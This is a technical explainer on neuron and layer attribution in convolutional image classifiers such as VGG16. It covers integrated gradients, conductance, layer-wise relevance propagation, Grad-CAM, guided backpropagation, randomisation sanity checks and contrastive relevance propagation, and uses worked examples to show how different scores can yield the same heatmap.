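# Visualising what a whole layer's neuron attributions mean in a convolutional network

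## Neurons, layers and attribution scores in a convolutional network

An attribution score measures how much a pixel, or a unit inside a neural network, contributed to one of the network's outputs. Researchers use attribution scores to explain why an image classifier labelled a photograph as it did. They usually show the scores as a heatmap, in which colour marks the places with high scores. This suits pixels, which lie on a flat grid. But an inner layer of a convolutional network, the kind of image classifier discussed here, computes up to several hundred numbers at every place in the image, each with its own attribution score. Researchers disagree about how to visualise all these scores.

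### Filters, channels and the activation tensor

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers to produce a score for each class it has learned, such as "dog" or "fireboat". Each convolutional layer contains filters, which are small blocks of weights. To apply a filter to one patch of the layer's input, the network multiplies each weight by the corresponding input value, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Most networks then replace a negative result with zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The resulting number is the activation of one hidden neuron. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights at every other patch, and all the neurons that share a filter form a channel.

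*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill, depicts a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. This cube is the activation tensor, and $A^k_{ij}$ below is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its 3 by 3 filters leave the size of the grid unchanged. Only the pooling layers shrink the grid, by keeping the largest value in each 2 by 2 square. Four of them come before the last block of convolutional layers, so the grid there measures 14 by 14. The number of channels has grown from 64 to 512 by then, so each layer in that block has 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 hidden neurons.

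Each of these neurons depends on far more of the image than its place on the grid suggests. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3 by 3 layers cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and three cover 7 by 7. Extending this calculation through the pooling layers shows that a neuron in the last convolutional layer draws on a region up to 196 pixels wide. A bright square in a 14 by 14 heatmap therefore marks the position of some neurons, but the pixels that drove them may lie well outside it.

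### Three questions about contribution

*RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Primary attribution identifies which pixels matter to the network's output, layer attribution identifies which hidden neurons matter to the output, and neuron attribution identifies which pixels matter to one hidden neuron. The same formulas often work for all three, because one can substitute a neuron's activation for the network's output.

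Primary, layer and neuron attribution measure different things. A neuron may depend heavily on the pixels of a dog's ear but have no effect on the score for "dog". Its neuron attribution then highlights the ear, while its layer attribution is zero. For VGG16, primary attribution gives 50,176 scores, one per pixel, and layer attribution for the last convolutional layer gives 100,352, one per neuron. Neuron attribution gives one score per pixel for a single neuron, so the whole layer would need about five billion scores.

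### Gradient times activation

The gradient of the output $F$ with respect to an activation $a$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when $a$ changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, yields this rate for every neuron in one backward pass. Gradient times activation multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}(a) = a \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

For pixels, the same product is called gradient times input. If the output were a plain weighted sum of the activations, each product would exactly equal that neuron's contribution to it. The activation alone is less informative because it is never negative after a ReLU, so it cannot show that a neuron counted against the class.

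A network is not a plain weighted sum, though, so its gradient describes its behaviour only near the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. Because of this flatness, called saturation, the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and so is the score, even though $x$ is the only input that could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

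The product of activation and gradient can also be too large, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) call overshoot in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. For example, if the output is $\max(a-1, 0)$ and the activation $a$ is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1. The neuron's score is then 1.1, eleven times the output.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by looking at the whole way from a neutral starting point to the actual image. The starting point $x'$ is the baseline, for image networks commonly a black image. One blends the baseline gradually into the image $x$, takes the gradient at each stage, averages, and multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

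$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 stages are enough. In the flat example above, the gradient is 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the rise in the output.

That agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in the output:

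$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives a score's size and sign their meaning. A score of 0.2 then adds 0.2 to the output's rise above the baseline, and a score of −0.2 subtracts 0.2 from it.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and they go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits the whole rise in output to the input that ends at 1. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the theory of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input half the credit. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

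They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, satisfy completeness together with three other conditions. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the claim fails as stated but holds with an extra axiom. The claim relies on a theorem about costs, which never fall when demand rises, whereas a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter.

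The choice of baseline affects what a heatmap means, because a score from integrated gradients is always relative to a baseline and the heatmap's colours do not show which one was used. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a blackbird's black pixels get no credit for the label "blackbird". One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline, and another is to use training images as baselines.

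### Conductance: the same accounting for hidden neurons

Conductance carries integrated gradients into the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues define it as the part of the pixel attributions that flows through a given hidden neuron, and they obtain it by splitting each gradient with the chain rule into the effect of the pixel on the neuron and the effect of the neuron on the output. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the definition reduces to something simpler:

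$$\text{Cond}(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

To compute conductance, one blends the baseline into the image in small steps, multiplies the change in the neuron's activation at each step by the gradient at that step, and adds up the products. In the overshoot example, the gradient is zero until the activation passes 1, so only the last 0.1 of the rise contributes, and the conductance is 0.1, the same as the output.

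Conductance is complete for each hidden layer on its own. All influence from the pixels has to pass through the layer, so at each step the neurons' contributions add up to the change in the output, and over all the steps they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Summing the scores of all the neurons in a channel gives a score for the channel.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with ablation on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using 100 photographs. For each photograph, they switched off the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded how far the class score dropped. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.07 with activation alone and 0.92 with gradient times activation. However, they warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is nearly the same calculation as taking a gradient. A more informative test removed several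 filters in order of conductance, and on average 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters were enough to change the label.

A complete set of scores still does not predict how the output changes when only some of the neurons are reset. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline values and reset them to those values. The summed conductances predicted the change in output about as poorly as the simple product of gradient and change in activation (a mean error of 255.5 against 255.3 in the second convolutional layer). They caution against generalising from this result because the simple product is still vulnerable to saturation.

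### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, do without a path of blended images. They start from the output, set its relevance equal to its value, and hand the relevance back one layer at a time. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

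$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the shares it receives. Suppose $R_k$ is 6 and two neurons supplied 4 and −1. These total 3, so the shares are 8 and −2, which add up to 6. Relevance is conserved from layer to layer, and every layer's scores add up to $F(x)$. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

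The division breaks down when the denominator is close to zero, so a common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number to prevent this. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. The same reasoning, applied to the part of the network above a hidden layer, shows that ε-LRP scores for that layer equal gradient times activation. So in a network like VGG16, two methods that look unrelated give nearly the same scores, and both have the saturation problem. The variant that Ancona and colleagues analyse also does not conserve relevance exactly, because it includes the biases in the denominator and the biases absorb some of the relevance.

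Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection to relevance propagation, that it can give different pixel scores for two networks that compute the same function. This objection is weaker for hidden neurons, because two such networks need not have the same neurons. Lucas and colleagues also note that integrated gradients, which give such networks the same pixel scores, can give them different scores when applied at a hidden layer.

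### From a layer of scores to a Grad-CAM heatmap

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, goes straight from a layer to a picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually apply it to the last convolutional layer. They compute the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to every activation in the layer and average the gradients over the $Z$ positions of each channel, which gives the channel a single weight:

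$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels position by position, and set negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

For VGG16 this leaves a 14 by 14 map, which software stretches to the size of the photograph and overlays in colour. The map is the sum of gradient times activation over the channels, except that each neuron gets its channel's average gradient instead of its own, and a ReLU is applied at the end. If one channel contributes 2 at some position and another contributes −1.5, the map shows only their sum, 0.5.

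Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because they want only the evidence for the chosen class. Without that step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. On the ImageNet localisation test, which requires a box around the object, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps of VGG16 had an error of 56.5 per cent for the top prediction, against 61.1 per cent for those drawn from pixel gradients. The network got the class wrong in 30.4 per cent of cases, so a good part of the error comes from the classification and not the heatmap. Results on single photographs can still be odd. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows VGG16 labelling a dog next to a book as a greyhound. The pixel gradients highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book.

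### Pictures made by optimisation

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the image strongly activates a chosen neuron or channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), another Distill article, contrasts this with attribution, which is used to find the part of an existing image that was responsible for the network's response.

Feature inversion also optimises an image, but the goal is to match a layer's activations for a given photograph. Anything missing from the reconstruction is, at least roughly, information that the layer has discarded.

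Research on image classifiers has dealt mainly with the final features and the classifier that uses them. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes work on earlier layers as being at an early stage and mostly confined to the top ones. Even a top layer can have about a hundred thousand scores, one per neuron, which makes it hard to decide what to draw. Grad-CAM reduces the last convolutional layer of VGG16 to one map of 196 values, while a feature visualisation of every channel would produce 512 images and an attribution heatmap for every neuron would produce 100,352.

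## How different attribution scores produce the same heatmap

To turn a layer's attribution scores into a heatmap, software adds up the channels, stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and converts the numbers into colours. Each step can give the same result for different scores. Some propagation rules also produce almost the same scores whichever class one asks about. Drawing the heatmap more carefully can reduce the problems caused by stretching and colouring, but it cannot recover the information lost in adding up the channels or correct scores that barely depend on the class.

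### Adding over channels

In a simple example, a layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and a linear read-out computes the class score as a weighted sum of the activations, with one fixed weight per channel. For one photograph, both channels have an activation of 1 at the top-left position and 0 everywhere else. The channel weights are 3 and 1 in network P, and 1 and 3 in network Q. Because the read-out is linear, gradient times activation gives each neuron's exact contribution to the class score.

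| | Score of channel 1, top left | Score of channel 2, top left | Heatmap, top left | Class score | Class score without channel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Network Q | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both heatmaps show 4 at the top left and 0 in the other three squares, but removing channel 1 lowers P's score by three points and Q's by only one. If channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to collars, P relies mostly on fur to recognise a dog, while Q relies mostly on the collar. Without the collar, P's score would fall to 3 and Q's to 1.

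Another attribution method would not reveal the difference. On a linear read-out without biases, integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline and ε-LRP give the same scores as gradient times activation. Grad-CAM also gives 4, since each channel has the same gradient at every position. Completeness does not help either, because it concerns only the total of the scores, which is the same in both networks.

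Even more information can be lost when scores have opposite signs, because they cancel. If channel 1 scores 5 and channel 2 scores −5, the heatmap shows 0, as it would if both had scored 0. But with scores of 5 and −5, removing channel 1 lowers the class score by 5 and removing channel 2 raises it by 5, whereas with two zeros, removing either changes nothing. A dark square can therefore mean that the layer contains nothing relevant at that position, or that it contains strong evidence both for and against the class. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so scores of 2 and −5 also produce a dark square. Adding up absolute values would turn 5 and −5 into 10, but 5 and 5 would also give 10.

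In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each square of the heatmap is the sum of 512 scores. You can change 511 of them freely and adjust the last to keep the sum the same. Across the 196 squares, this gives 100,156 independent ways to change the scores without changing the heatmap. To distinguish between these sets of scores, a visualisation has to show more than one number per position. A picture of the whole layer may or may not do this in a useful way.

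### Upsampling and smoothing

When software stretches a 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels, each value spreads over a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, fills the space between grid points with weighted averages. Halfway between grid values of 4 and 0, the heatmap shows 2, although no neuron there has that score. Interpolation by itself loses little information, since a reader could still recover the original values at the grid points. But the smooth outline suggests more precision than the grid has. Two networks that respond to different details within the same square, such as an ear and a collar, can produce the same blob.

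Smoothing destroys information. Suppose a row of the map is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, and a filter replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Away from the ends, every value becomes 1. A row of ones gives the same result, so the smoothed map doesn't show whether the network relied on every position or on every other one.

Some smoothing is meant to make a heatmap easier to read. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, use two standard image-processing operations: closing, which fills small holes, and opening, which removes small isolated specks. They point out that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case tidying the heatmap makes it less faithful. They therefore recommend making these operations a separate setting that the user can adjust.

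### Colour scaling and clipping

Heatmaps usually show the largest attribution score at full brightness and scale the others in proportion, so the colours don't show the scores' absolute size. A map with the values 4 and 2 gets the same colours as one with the values 40 and 20, even if the class score for the first map is a tenth of the class score for the second.

Proportional scaling also hides most of the attribution when a few scores are much larger than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph that GoogLeNet labels "fireboat". They computed integrated gradients from a black baseline and drew the positive scores on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The picture showed some water jets to the left of the boat, but not the boat or the jets to its right. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7 per cent of the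 total attribution. In a set of 63 images, it took around 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80 per cent of the total. The result was similar for gradient times input and for guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient on its way back to the pixels.

Clipping makes more of the scores visible by giving every score above a chosen threshold full brightness. In the fireboat image, some of the pixels that together hold 75 per cent of the positive attribution have only a twenty-fifth of the largest score. On a proportional scale their brightness is about 10 out of 255, which looks black. Clipping the top 1 per cent of the scores raises it to about 50, which is visible. However, differences above the threshold are lost, so a score of 500 may look the same as a score of 50.

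Colouring scores by size alone, without their sign, also makes different scores look alike. Evidence for a class then looks the same as evidence against it, and the maps of two very different networks can look similar. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest green for positive scores and red for negative ones. They also found many negative scores right beside positive ones, probably on opposite sides of an edge, which add clutter but little information. They advise showing both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they turn out to be redundant.

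Five ophthalmologists compared different drawings of the same attribution scores in a study of whether how the scores are drawn matters to experts. The scores came from a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Two of the five doctors saw each photograph, graded the disease, and then chose which of two drawings better supported their assessment.

With 87 photographs, the doctors preferred the proportional drawing by about two to one over a clipped one, which cut off scores above the 95th percentile and below the 30th. The proportional drawing more often missed important features, while the clipped one more often highlighted irrelevant ones. In a second comparison, with 51 photographs, they preferred outlines around the important regions to the clipped drawing, again by about two to one. When they did not choose the outlines, their reason in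 31 of 36 cases was that the outlines missed something.

The study measured preference, not diagnostic accuracy. Its error bars treat every judgement as independent, although all of them came from the same five people. Still, the scores were identical within each comparison, so the differences in the doctors' reactions must come from how the scores were drawn.

### Guided backpropagation and the recovered image

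In the cases so far, different scores produce the same heatmap. With some propagation rules, however, the scores themselves hardly change when the target class changes.

Guided backpropagation is the best-known example. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Its maps are much cleaner than plain gradients and show crisp outlines of the object. But *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that, for VGG16 and a photograph of a tabby cat, the map stays almost the same whichever class it is meant to explain.

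Their explanation starts from a small network with random weights: one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer that computes the class scores. For one patch $y$ of the image, with filters $w_i$ and output weights $V_i$ for the chosen class, guided backpropagation yields

$$m(y) = \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i$$

The sum includes only the filters that respond to the patch, so each has a positive dot product with the patch. The class affects the sum only through the weights $V_i$, and the method sets negative values of $V_i$ to zero, so no filter is subtracted. If there are many random filters, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel and their components along it add up. The sum therefore resembles the patch, and the patches together resemble the photograph, whatever the class.

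In a simple example, a patch has two numbers, (1, 0), and the filters that respond to it are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Class A weights these filters by 1 and −1, and class B by −1 and 1. The plain gradients are therefore opposites, (0, 2) for A and (0, −2) for B. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, which gives (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B, so both results contain the patch. With hundreds of filters, the parts that differ mostly cancel out.

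The argument depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to recover the image closely. A network without convolutions, in which every neuron sees the whole image, would need far more neurons. In their experiments, even 70,000 hidden neurons in such a network gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

Trained weights are not random, so the theory applies less directly to real classifiers. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, and later layers filter out more of the background, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues argue that this part still does not depend on the class. In VGG16, two neurons picked at random from the first fully connected layer had very similar weight distributions, which suggests that guided backpropagation gives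 nearly the same pixel map for every neuron in that layer. Mixing these maps in different proportions for different classes then changes little. This step is an approximation, but their measurements support it. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps of two randomly chosen classes was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation, in both trained and untrained networks. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided map hardly changed.

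### Why products of non-negative matrices converge

Some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation have a similar fault with a different cause. The $z^+$-rule divides the relevance of a neuron only among the inputs that contributed positively to it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{\max(a_i w_{ik}, 0)}{\sum_h \max(a_h w_{hk}, 0)}$$

In the earlier example, where two neurons supplied 4 and −1, the first now receives all 6 units of relevance and the second receives nothing. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, wrote this rule as a matrix for each layer. To get a pixel map, one starts with a vector $v$ that contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for all other classes, and multiplies it by the matrices one after another:

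$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

None of these matrices has a negative entry. Each column of $Z_1$ is the pixel map of one neuron in the first hidden layer. Each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is the pixel map of one neuron in the second hidden layer, and it is a weighted average of the first-layer maps with no negative weights. These averages are more alike than the maps they combine, and each later layer averages the maps again. As a result, almost all neurons near the output have the same pixel map, including the class neurons.

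For example, suppose each layer has two neurons and every matrix is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Class A starts with relevance (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and after three (0.5625, 0.4375) and (0.4375, 0.5625). After ten layers, both are (0.5, 0.5) to three decimal places.

Sixt and colleagues prove in general that, as the number of matrices grows, their product approaches a rank-one matrix, $c\gamma^T$, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma \cdot v)\,c$, so the class affects only the factor $\gamma \cdot v$, which makes the whole map stronger or weaker. The usual colour scaling removes this remaining difference. The proof excludes sequences of matrices that, in the limit, have a column of zeros or two columns at right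 angles, because the averaging then does not mix all the maps.

Negative entries can prevent the convergence. If the matrix in the example had 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, the relevance of class A would go from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) and then to (2.5, −1.5), moving further from that of class B at every layer. This is why ε-LRP, which keeps the negative contributions, does not converge, whereas the $z^+$-rule does, although both are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The growing numbers also suggest that keeping negative contributions adds noise.

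Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. They used 200 images for each of three networks: a small one, VGG16, and ResNet-50, which is deeper and has shortcuts that carry activations past some layers. In one test, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, they computed VGG16's $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the absolute differences summed to 0.000371.

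They also started the backward pass from two random vectors instead of class scores. At the lowest layers, the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, was at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule they tested. DeepLIFT was one of the exceptions. It compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed the mixing, the vectors converged under DeepLIFT too, as the theory predicts. Because the starting vectors were arbitrary, the finding also applies to neuron attribution, so maps for different neurons in the same layer can be nearly identical.

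Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed the problem in AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They made maps of each photograph for its three most probable classes and for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred, and the maps were almost identical. They blamed the pattern of active neurons and of the maximum values selected by the pooling layers, which is the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. Their results for plain gradients count against it, because gradients pass through the same pattern and still differ between classes.

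To address this, Gu and colleagues proposed making a second map for "everything except this class" and subtracting it from the first, which leaves only the pixels that matter more to the chosen class. The subtraction makes the maps differ by class, but if the two original maps are almost equal, only small differences remain. Sixt and colleagues consider the underlying problem unsolved.

Another remedy applies the ordinary rule to the fully connected layers and a modified rule only to the convolutional ones. In VGG16, changing the class then changes how bright each region of the heatmap is, but not which details appear within a region. In ResNet-50, the maps still converge across the whole image.

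The fault is worst in pixel maps because the relevance has passed through every layer by the time it reaches the pixels. A layer attribution for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 involves only the three fully connected layers above it, so it probably keeps more of the difference between classes. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM do not have this fault. Grad-CAM heatmaps for two classes can still look the same because of the sum over channels, because of how the heatmaps are drawn, or because the network uses the same region for both classes.

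### Tests with random weights, and their critics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two simple tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. A map that explains the trained network should change when its weights are randomised. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

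Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. On a network trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

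Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps did not change however many layers they randomised. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the code, which kept the maps identical even when the early layers had random weights. Without the bug, randomising the early layers does change the maps, but their corrected test still found that randomising the last layer, which determines the predicted class, had no effect.

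When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers in Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the shape of the object shows through whatever the gradient is. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost at once when they kept them. Drawing the heatmap in absolute values removes the signs, which carried the information about the network.

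Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One problem is that the test rewards noise. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so the similarity is very low, which counts as a pass. A method that drew random dots would do extremely well. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

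The other problem is that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of still water, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the patch should stay dark. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG16 and randomised everything from layer 12 upwards with five different seeds. In the maps from relevance propagation, the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed visible. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated because the shortcuts carry activations around that layer, so a map that hardly changes can still be accurate.

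They also found that a different test reverses the ranking. When they covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, in order of attribution score, guided backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation predicted the effect on the output better than gradients or integrated gradients did. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) suggest that this is because the high-scoring pixels activate many neurons, so removing them disrupts almost any decision. If so, a method can do well in the covering test without showing what favours one class over another.

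The objections weaken the randomisation test as a way to rank methods, but they do not apply to the comparison that gave near-identical maps for the cat and the spaniel. That comparison used one trained network with its weights intact, and it did not score methods by how much their maps differed from those of a random network. Some overlap between the two maps is reasonable because both classes rely on the same lower layers, but a difference of less than a thousandth is too small when other methods give clearly different maps.

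Researchers still disagree about why the maps change so little when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues point to large activations, which tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG16 by propagating only the largest or only the smallest tenth of the non-zero activations in a layer. For high layers, the two maps were practically the same, so activation size does not seem to be decisive. Zheng and colleagues instead extend the image-recovery argument of Nie and colleagues. Each modified rule filters out negative terms, and even with random weights, what is left at each layer lines up with that layer's activations and eventually with the photograph.

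They present a further experiment as evidence against Sixt and colleagues. When they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content, although by their reading of the convergence theory, no change in the top layers should affect the maps. The experiment may be inconclusive, since matrices made mostly of zeros can easily have the all-zero or perpendicular columns that the convergence proof excludes.

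Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier and reports two kinds of correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies attribution methods and their failures, lists failing such checks as a common consequence of modified backpropagation rules and gives guided backpropagation as its example.

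## The case for heatmaps, one neuron at a time

One response to heatmaps that look alike is to compute a separate heatmap for each hidden neuron or channel. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an ordinary heatmap as many processes inside the network laid on top of each other. If this overlap is the problem, the solution is to separate the processes, which doesn't require a new kind of picture.

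Heatmaps have practical advantages over images made by optimisation. They assign scores to the photograph's own pixels, so a reader can see whether the bright area lies on a dog's ear or on its collar, whereas an optimised image may contain shapes that the photograph does not. Heatmaps are also quick to compute, since relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. Gu and colleagues needed 0.18 seconds per map for VGG16 on a graphics processor. Anyone can test a heatmap by covering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the class score, or the neuron's activation, falls.

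### Contrastive relevance propagation

The $z^+$-rule gives all neurons in a high layer nearly the same pixel map. The contrastive method that Gu and colleagues developed for classes also works for hidden neurons. It subtracts from a neuron's map what that map has in common with the map of an imaginary opposite neuron.

Suppose the neuron has activation $S$. One first propagates $S$ back to the pixels in the usual way, which gives a map $R$. To make the opposite neuron, one reverses the sign of every weight that feeds the original neuron and leaves all the lower layers as they are. Propagating the same amount $S$ from this opposite gives a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$. The contrastive map is the difference, with negative values set to zero:

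$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The opposite of a class can also be all the other classes, with $S$ divided equally among them. Gu and colleagues do not use this version for hidden neurons, because the other neurons in a layer are not the opposite of the chosen neuron. In both versions, each of the two maps sums to $S$, so one can subtract them directly. Other backpropagation methods would have to rescale the maps first, and a single noisy pixel could distort the scale.

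In a simple example, a photograph shows a lion and a tiger, and neurons $x$ and $y$ both take input from the same two lower neurons, each with an activation of 1. The first lower neuron passes 51 per cent of its relevance to the lion's pixels and 49 per cent to the tiger's, and the second does the reverse. Neuron $x$ has weights of 3 and −1 for these inputs, and neuron $y$ has weights of −1 and 3, so both have an activation of 2.

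| | Lion | Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map of $x$ | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary map of $y$ | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Map of the opposite of $x$ | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Contrastive map of $x$ | 0.04 | 0 |
| Contrastive map of $y$ | 0 | 0.04 |

The ordinary maps look the same, while the contrastive maps highlight different animals. But the usual colour scale shows a value of 0.04 at full brightness, so the reader cannot tell that the neuron and its opposite shared 98 per cent of the relevance.

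Gu and colleagues tried the method on a photograph that VGG16 classified as a toyshop. They chose eight active neurons from the first fully connected layer, which has no spatial grid. Each neuron in this layer depends on the whole image, so the maps could not differ merely because of the neurons' positions. Ordinary relevance propagation gave eight almost identical maps. The contrastive maps for three of the neurons highlighted a lion, a gorilla and a monkey. Two more highlighted the eyes of an elephant and a bird, one highlighted a panda, and the last two highlighted a tiger.

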